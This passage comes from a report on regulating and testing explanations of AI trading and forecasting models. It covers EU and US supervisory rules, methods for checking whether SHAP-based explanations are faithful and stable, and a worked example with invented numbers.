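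National supervisors can still put pressure on firms. In *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026), the Dutch authority AFM told firms that it expects trading algorithms to be "explainable, auditable" and free of unintended behaviour. It also said it would request the yearly validation reports of some firms and banks in the third quarter of 2026.

The testing duties are more concrete, but some have little to do with forecasts. In the yearly stress test, a firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the past six months. A network that makes terrible forecasts could pass. A search for damaging inputs, like the one by Deza and colleagues, would be a better way to check that an algorithm works in stressed markets, but RTS 6 does not prescribe one.

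ESMA says firms should consider testing again after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

The rules on limits work even if nobody understands the network. ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override alone, from soft blocks, which warn the trader that an order is close to a limit. When a program splits a large order into pieces, the limits must apply to the whole order as well as to the pieces. Otherwise the fund could buy 20,000 shares despite a limit of 1,000 by placing 200 orders of 100.

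### Trading models under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes heavier duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. ESMA states that AI-based algorithmic trading is currently outside this category, although the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review. The financial uses on the list concern decisions about individual people. They include evaluating a person's creditworthiness (law firm DLA Piper, 2026) and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance (law firm William Fry).

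Whether a system is "high-risk" therefore doesn't depend on how much money is at stake. A small model that helps decide who gets a loan can be high-risk, while a trading network that could lose a billion euros is not. A trading model could still come under the stricter rules as part of a larger product, because a broad-purpose system counts as high-risk as a whole if one of its functions does.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet, even to the listed uses. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force have postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Trading systems that interact directly with the public may have to meet the Act's separate transparency requirements.

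### American guidance for banks

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a letter of 17 April, replaces the earlier US guidance, SR 11-7. Model risk is the danger that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because of a model. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with two other bank regulators, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not addressed to independent hedge funds.

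The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* creates no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law.

Explanation is one option among several in this guidance. To check that a model's design is sound, a bank may evaluate the theory behind it, but for some models "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank could therefore defend an opaque network by comparing it with simpler models. It would still need to understand the network's limitations, compare its forecasts with outcomes and keep monitoring it as markets change. If performance deteriorates, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. The bank also needs to carry out these checks on models it buys from vendors, even if the vendor keeps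 the code secret.

The guidance excludes generative AI (including language models) and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them under their own risk management. It therefore covers a regression that forecasts returns, but not the much more complex trading agents that write out reasons for their decisions.

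## How to test an explanation of a market forecast

Supervisors, risk managers and investors who ask for an explanation also need a way to tell whether it is correct, but many people settle for one that sounds reasonable. *RegimeFolio* (2025), which describes a system for choosing stock portfolios, is a typical case. Its SHAP values ranked momentum indicators highest in calm markets, which fits the idea that trends persist when markets are calm. The paper concludes from patterns like this that its models capture genuine economic relationships and not accidents of the data.

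A sensible ranking doesn't show that a model has learned a real market pattern, because SHAP values describe whatever the model has learned, including chance patterns. If momentum had ranked low in calm markets, someone could have explained that too, perhaps by saying that investors correct small mispricings when little else is happening. Researchers also tend to choose inputs they expect to matter, so almost any ranking will look sensible. If a researcher can defend 16 of a model's 20 inputs, the top three inputs in a random ranking will all be defensible about half the time.

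People are not good at noticing bad explanations. In randomized trials reported in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), participants estimated people's ages with help from a model. Even faulty explanations of the model's predictions did not significantly reduce participants' trust in it.

Market data don't include a right answer to compare an explanation with. Baer (2026) notes in *xaitimesynth* that real time series rarely come with a record of which moments drive a prediction. Testers therefore either create data with a known answer or check whether the explanation has the consequences a correct one should have.

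### Data with a known answer

In the Heston model, a standard model for pricing options, an asset's volatility itself changes at random:

$$dS = \sqrt{v}\,S\,dW_1, \qquad dv = \kappa(\theta - v)\,dt + \sigma\sqrt{v}\,dW_2$$

Here $S$ is the asset's price, $v$ is its variance, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are sources of random shocks with correlation $\rho$. The variance starts at $v_0$ and drifts back towards a long-run level $\theta$ at speed $\kappa$, while $\sigma$ sets how strongly it fluctuates. The five parameters $\rho$, $v_0$, $\theta$, $\kappa$ and $\sigma$ determine the price of every option.

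In *Interpretability in deep learning for finance*, Brigo, Huang and colleagues (2020) generated 10,000 random sets of five parameters. For each set, they calculated the implied volatilities of 88 options, one for each combination of 11 strikes (the prices at which the options let their owners buy) and 8 maturities. They then trained two neural networks to estimate the parameters from the volatilities. One was fully connected, and the other was convolutional, a type common in image recognition that scans small patches of its input.

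Economists know roughly which options should reveal each parameter. Options that expire soon, for example, should reveal the starting variance, because the variance has had little time to drift. The researchers compared these expectations with each network's average absolute Shapley values:

| Parameter | Options that should matter most | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
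| Starting variance $v_0$ | Strike near the current price, short maturity | As expected | Longer maturities too |
| Correlation $\rho$ | Strike far from the current price, mainly short maturity | As expected | As expected |
| Volatility of variance $\sigma$ | Strike far from the current price, mainly short maturity | As expected | Mainly strikes near the current price |
| Speed $\kappa$ | Short and long maturities, whose contrast reveals the speed | As expected | As expected |
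| Long-run variance $\theta$ | Long maturity | As expected | As expected |

LIME did much worse. The options it ranked highest seemed randomly scattered, and its results can differ between runs. Brigo and colleagues also tried DeepLIFT, the basis of Naviglio and Lillo's DeepExplainer, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Both methods work backwards through a network's layers. They conclude that these methods did not match financial intuition either.

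That comparison was uneven because the study checked the Shapley values for each parameter separately but reported DeepLIFT and LRP only for all five parameters together. In the combined results, LRP and the Shapley values both gave more weight to short maturities in the fully connected network. The study is therefore better evidence against LIME than against DeepLIFT or LRP.

When an explanation disagrees with theory, either the explanation method or the network may be wrong. The researchers blamed LIME for its scattered results, but when the convolutional network's Shapley values disagreed with theory, they blamed the network. They had some reason to, since its average error for the starting variance was 6.47 per cent, compared with 1.07 per cent for the fully connected network. A tester can avoid the ambiguity by applying the explanation method to a known formula instead of a network.

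The test is also much easier than explaining a market forecast. The five parameters determine all 88 volatilities exactly, whereas almost all the variation in monthly stock returns is unpredictable.

### Planting an effect in real data

A tester can add a known effect to real data, which keeps its noise, then retrain the model and check whether the explanation finds the effect. Zhao and Ma (2025), in *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, did this with daily sales at Walmart stores. They used a single tree-based model as a surrogate for the combination of many models that made the forecasts, so that SHAP values were easy to calculate. They then added an artificial effect of price on sales. In their illustration, raising an item's price from $10 to $11 reduces sales from 102 units to 92. After retraining the surrogate on the altered data, they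 found a correlation of 0.961 between the SHAP values for price and the added effects.

This is a good result, but correlation doesn't measure scale. SHAP values half as large as the true effects could have the same correlation with them. The scales did differ in this test, which Zhao and Ma attribute to how they constructed the planted effect. The test also involved only the surrogate, so it doesn't show that the original combination of models would have used price in the same way.

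They warn that the test mainly covers an input's separate effect and may miss interactions. Suppose the tester plants two signals, each randomly +1 or −1, and returns rise by 1 when the signals match and fall by 1 when they differ. Neither signal has any effect on average. If the model learns this perfectly, each signal's Shapley value is half the planted effect, either +0.5 or −0.5, so its correlation with the planted effect is 1. Yet someone who looks only at one signal's Shapley values will see that it raises some forecasts and lowers others, but not that the other signal determines which.

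Sales are also easier to forecast than returns. Of the 70 department-level series in the experiment, 94 per cent were more predictable than pure noise, compared with 16 per cent of the series for individual products. When a series was close to noise, the surrogate was much worse at imitating the original forecasts. Finding a strong planted effect proves little, so a test on market data should use one about as weak as real market signals.

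### Removing the important inputs

If an explanation identifies the right inputs, removing them should change the forecast a lot. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two versions of this test. Comprehensiveness is the change in the forecast when the tester removes the $k$ highest-ranked inputs, and sufficiency is the change when the tester keeps only those inputs. Since a market forecast can move in either direction, it makes sense to use absolute changes:

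$$\text{comprehensiveness} = |f(x) - f(x_{\text{without top }k})|, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = |f(x) - f(x_{\text{only top }k})|$$

A faithful explanation has a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score.

Removing any input can change a forecast, so a test that removes the inputs an explanation ranks as most important needs a control. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) compared removing inputs in order of importance with removing them in random order for 30 series of grocery sales. The ranked order changed the forecasts faster, with an average gap of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.24 between series. If the gaps are normally distributed, the ranking did no better than a random order for nearly one series in five. A method can therefore pass on average and still explain a particular forecast poorly.

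Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, ran a test on exchange rates, among other data. They took a large pretrained forecasting model and replaced the lags that each explanation ranked highest with the average of the data. A forecast passed if

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{top}}}{|\hat y|} \ge \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_{\text{top}} \ge \gamma\,\Delta_{\text{control}}$$

where $\hat y$ is the original forecast, $\Delta_{\text{top}}$ is the change after replacing the top lags, and $\Delta_{\text{control}}$ is the change after replacing random or low-ranked ones. The thresholds are $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, with $\gamma$ greater than 1. These are the pass rates for exchange rates:

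| Explanation method | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 17.3% |
| Attention weights (the model's own weights on past steps) | 13.3% |
| TimeSHAP (Shapley values for sequences) | 67.6% |
| Integrated gradients (gradients added up between a baseline and the actual input) | 83.8% |
| Semantic flow (changes in the model's internal state) | 88.9% |

Attention weights did worse than a random ranking. Semantic flow, the researchers' own method, did best, but this may owe more to the test than to the method. In the published formula, a lag's score is a running total of quantities that are never negative, so the scores never fall from one lag to the next. The method therefore ranks the lags in the same order for every forecast, and in the published example the most recent lags rank highest. The latest exchange rate is usually the best guide to the next one, so a rule that always picked the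 most recent lags, without examining the model, would probably have passed about as often. A removal test on prices should include that rule as a control.

The formula also needs adjusting for returns, because a forecast return is often close to zero and dividing by it can make a trivial change look large.

### Price histories that could not have happened

The hardest part of a removal test is choosing a replacement for the removed input. Suppose a share has traded near $80 for a month and its long-run average is $50. If a tester replaces three days of prices with that average, the input will show a 37.5 per cent crash and a full recovery three days later. This artificial crash may change the forecast dramatically, even if the original prices on those days had little effect on it.

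*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by replacing a removed stretch of data with its usual seasonal pattern, adjusted to the current level. This works for electricity demand, which has a strong daily cycle, but stock returns have no comparable pattern. For a stock, a better replacement might be the actual data from a similar company over the same dates.

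The choice of replacement can change which explanation method ranks best. In experiments on language models, *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found that the ranking of methods changed significantly depending on how words were replaced. A tester should therefore try several replacements and distrust a result that depends on one of them. Retraining without the inputs, as Han and colleagues did with Chinese stocks, avoids artificial histories, but it measures whether a new model needs those inputs, not whether the original model used them.

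### Retraining the model

An explanation can be faithful to one model and still be a poor guide to others that forecast equally well. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this is unavoidable when inputs overlap. Suppose one model relies more on momentum and an equally good model relies more on volatility. A faithful explanation has to change its ranking from one model to the other, so it isn't stable. A stable explanation, which gives the same ranking for both, has to be wrong about one of them or rank the two inputs as tied.

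The simplest measure of stability is the flip rate, the share of retrained models in which two inputs swap places. For a formal test, the tester trains $M$ models with different random seeds and calculates

$$Z = \frac{\bar\Delta}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average difference in importance between the two inputs and $s$ is its standard deviation across models. If $Z$ is below 1.96 in absolute value, the order is not reliable. A large $Z$ shows that the order is reliable on average, but not necessarily in a single model. If the average difference is half the standard deviation and the differences follow a bell curve, 25 models give a $Z$ of 2.5, yet about 31 per cent of individual models will have the opposite order.

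In 52 of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found at least one pair of correlated inputs with a flip rate above 10 per cent. In a simulation of 6,602 rejected loan applications, the main reason given to 43 per cent of applicants depended on which of 25 models the lender used. Correlation alone doesn't cause these changes. In real data from the lender Lending Club, correlated inputs never swapped places in the importance ranking because their importance clearly differed.

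Their remedy is to average SHAP values over many models and report a tie when inputs remain too close to separate. They recommend at least $2.71\,s^2/\bar\Delta^2$ models, which leaves about a 5 per cent chance that the average has the wrong order. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) estimates how important an input is across all models that fit well, including models fitted to resampled data. Both methods describe a family of models, so a fund that trades on one network still needs an explanation of that network.

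Explanations of neural networks can be especially unstable. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared the five highest-ranked inputs in every pair of 20 retrained models. For a neural network, on average 38% of the inputs that appeared in either list appeared in both, so two lists typically shared two or three inputs. The figures for two tree-based models were 76% and 80%.

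A stock model's performance can depend heavily on its random seed. In *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026), the seed decided only which 60,000 of about 190,000 training examples a model received. Sharpe ratios for the same design and test period differed by as much as 4.39 between seeds, while the average differences between designs were at most 0.60. Anyone explaining the best run may therefore be explaining a lucky result.

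### Other periods

Testers should also compare periods, and retrain the model when they do. *Predicting Market Troughs* (2025) calculated SHAP values for one trained model in two parts of a test period from July 2023 to June 2025. The rankings were similar, which the paper takes as evidence that the learned relationships are robust to changes in the market. But a model that isn't retrained keeps using its inputs in the same way, so its SHAP values would look the same even if high volatility had stopped preceding market recoveries halfway through the test.

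*Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a study of inflation forecasts, refits its model as time passes, calculates SHAP values only for data the model has not yet seen, and averages them over all the forecasts. This prevents the explanation from attributing importance to noise the model memorized in training. The procedure still doesn't show that an input improved the forecasts, which requires comparing them with actual inflation.

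### When a SHAP value can be read as an effect

Even a stable SHAP value is easy to misread. In October 2026, Günther, Szabados and colleagues argued in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that the natural readings of SHAP values are valid only if the model is stable and additive. In their example, a heart disease model gives age a SHAP value of −0.22 for a patient aged 43 and zero for one aged 53. A doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the younger patient were older, but a model with interactions between features may predict a lower risk.

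Each input's share can depend on all the inputs, so changing one input can change every share. In the earlier toy model, buying pressure has a share of 2.5 when the price has already moved, but its arrival raises the forecast by only 1 because it also lowers the price move's share from 0 to −1.5.

This can't happen in an additive model, which is a sum of separate curves, because each input's share depends only on that input. A plot of the shares shows exactly how the forecast responds to it. SHAP is therefore most trustworthy for additive models, but people need it least there because they can already read the curves directly. The argument is still useful for networks, because a network may be nearly additive among similar cases even if it isn't additive overall.

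Stability here means that similar cases have similar shares. Formally, the shares are stable in a region around a case $x_0$ if

$$|\phi_j(x) - \phi_j(x_0)| \le \varepsilon_j$$

for every input $j$, whose share is $\phi_j$, and every case $x$ in the region. The forecast itself can then differ from the one for $x_0$ by at most the sum of the $\varepsilon_j$. If the forecast jumps around among similar stocks, at least some of the shares must jump too, and a single share tells the reader little about how the model treats such stocks.

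Günther and colleagues also prove that an additive formula approximates the model in that region if each share is almost determined by its own input. If the variance in each share that its input doesn't explain is at most $\varepsilon$, the formula's mean squared error is at most $n^2\varepsilon$ for $n$ inputs. This bound is loose. With 20 inputs and an unexplained standard deviation of 0.01 percentage points per share, the typical error could be as large as 0.2 points, which is a lot for a monthly return forecast.

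Their practical check is more informative. They take the 50 cases most similar to the one being explained, change one input directly in each, and record the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If these are close together, the SHAP plot is a fair guide to what the input does, but if they are far apart, the reader should ignore the plot's slope. Naviglio and Lillo's network would probably have failed this check, because the effect of the latest return depended on the direction of the latest trade.

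### Tests with people

An explanation can be faithful and stable but useless to its readers. The most direct test of usefulness is whether people who have seen the explanation predict what the model will do in new cases more accurately than people who haven't.

Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHTS*, ran an experiment of this kind with stock prices. They showed 103 people six examples of a model's forecasts for Microsoft, Amazon and General Electric, then asked them to pick out the same model's forecasts from three options. People were right 77 per cent of the time when the researchers' method chose the examples and 68 per cent when an older method did, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The difference between the two methods was not quite significant (p = 0.08). The model was also very simple, repeating the previous price with some noise added. The experiment shows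 that people can learn to recognise such a model from examples, but not that they could do so with a network that has 20 interacting inputs.

Results from other fields are discouraging. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts and see how a model's predictions and explanations changed. They still predicted its output only slightly better than chance, and the explanations did not help, even when the model was linear.

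Helping people make better decisions is a different goal from helping them understand a model. In *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (2024), people traded a Japanese stock with help from an AI that predicted its price. When they saw only explanations that supported the AI's most likely prediction, they tended to follow it. Seeing all nine explanations weakened the prediction's influence. The selected explanations led to better results than the prediction alone. But an explanation that makes people follow a model helps only when the model is right, so a test should include cases where the model is wrong.

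A fund would particularly like its staff to foresee when a forecast will fail. *Why Does My Model Fail?* (2019) explained large errors in retail sales forecasts, and people who saw the explanations agreed more strongly that they understood why the errors occurred. This result measures only people's own opinion of their understanding. A stricter test would have asked them to predict which forecasts would fail. There seems to be no published test of this kind for market forecasts.

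### The tests in order

The tests are easiest to use in a sequence that starts with whether there is anything worth explaining. Suppose a fund has a network that forecasts next month's returns on 1,000 stocks from 20 inputs. Its report, based on SHAP values, claims that the network relies mainly on momentum and that the past 12 months' return matters more than the past 6 months'. It also claims that higher momentum raises a stock's forecast, and that the strategy works because investors react slowly to news. The fund should write these claims down before testing, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. All the numbers below are invented:

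| Step | Result | Verdict | Evidence about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trade on the forecasts for 120 new months | Gain of 0.6% a month, t-statistic 2.2 | Pass | Market |
| 2. Plant a weak signal worth ±0.5 points a month | SHAP values average ±0.35, with the right sign | Pass | Explanation method |
| 3. Plant two signals that work only together | Each gets half the credit, and the report mentions no interaction | Fail | Explanation method |
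| 4. Replace both momentum inputs with those of similar companies | Forecasts move by 0.30 points, against 0.10 for two random inputs | Pass | Model |
| 5. Retrain 25 times and compare momentum with company size | Momentum ranks first in all 25 | Pass | Family of models |
| 6. Compare 12-month with 6-month momentum in the same 25 networks | 12-month momentum ranks higher in 15 | Fail | Family of models |
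| 7. Retrain on two separate decades | Momentum's share of total SHAP is 46%, then 24%, behind size | Fail | Models and possibly the market |
| 8. Raise both momentum inputs by 10 points in 50 similar stocks | Forecasts change by between −0.15 and +0.25 points | Fail | Model |
| 9. Ask analysts which of two stocks the network prefers | 61% correct without the report, 63% with it | Fail | Readers |
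| 10. Compare the returns with those of a simple momentum rule | Alpha of 0.1% a month, t-statistic 0.5 | No clear advantage | Market |

If monthly stock returns have a standard deviation of 10 per cent, the signal in step 2 accounts for 0.25 per cent of their variance, which is about as weak as real signals. The network underestimates the signal, as a conservative model should, and the SHAP values reflect that underestimate. Step 3 shows that the report may have missed real interactions, and step 8 confirms that it has.

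The fund can repair some of the claims. In step 6, the two momentum inputs differ by 1.25 percentage points of total SHAP on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so $Z$ is only 1.25. The fund would need at least 44 networks to rank their averages reliably, and it would do better to report the two inputs as one group. The failure in step 8 disappears when the fund separates the 50 stocks by turnover. Among rarely traded stocks, raising momentum always raises the forecast, by 0.05 to 0.25 points. Among heavily traded stocks, the change ranges from −0.15 to +0.02 points.

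In step 9, each group has 40 analysts who answer 20 questions, so a difference of two points is within the margin of error. The fund then gives a third group a corrected, more faithful explanation, which says that momentum matters mainly for rarely traded stocks. This group gets 74 per cent right, so the corrected explanation is also more useful.

Other tests described earlier fit into this sequence. The gradient stress test belongs after step 8, because it searches for input changes that disrupt the trades. If a language model writes the report, someone should check the report's sentences against the SHAP values before the analysts read it. The displaced-predictor test, which gives the model inputs from the wrong years, belongs with step 10.

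### From the model to the market

Steps 4, 8 and 9 don't use the returns that followed the forecasts, so their results can be evidence that the network relies on momentum, but not that momentum predicts returns.

Step 7 is harder to interpret. The networks learned different things from the two decades, perhaps because the market changed, or perhaps because of chance patterns in the returns. Agreement between models is also ambiguous. *TempShap* (2026) found that one input dominated the forecasts of several types of model trained on the same exchange-rate data. The result is therefore less likely to be due to the design of one model, but models trained on the same data can all learn the same chance pattern.

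Steps 1 and 10 do use later returns. Their results suggest that the fund found a pattern that continued for ten years, and that a much simpler rule would have captured most of it. This is useful information for an investor who pays high fees for the network.

None of the ten steps tests the claim that the strategy works because investors react slowly to news. Momentum could predict returns for other reasons, such as investors chasing rising prices. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations without using the network, by studying a new reporting rule that sped up news from large companies only. If slow reactions are the cause, momentum should weaken in those companies and stay the same in the rest.
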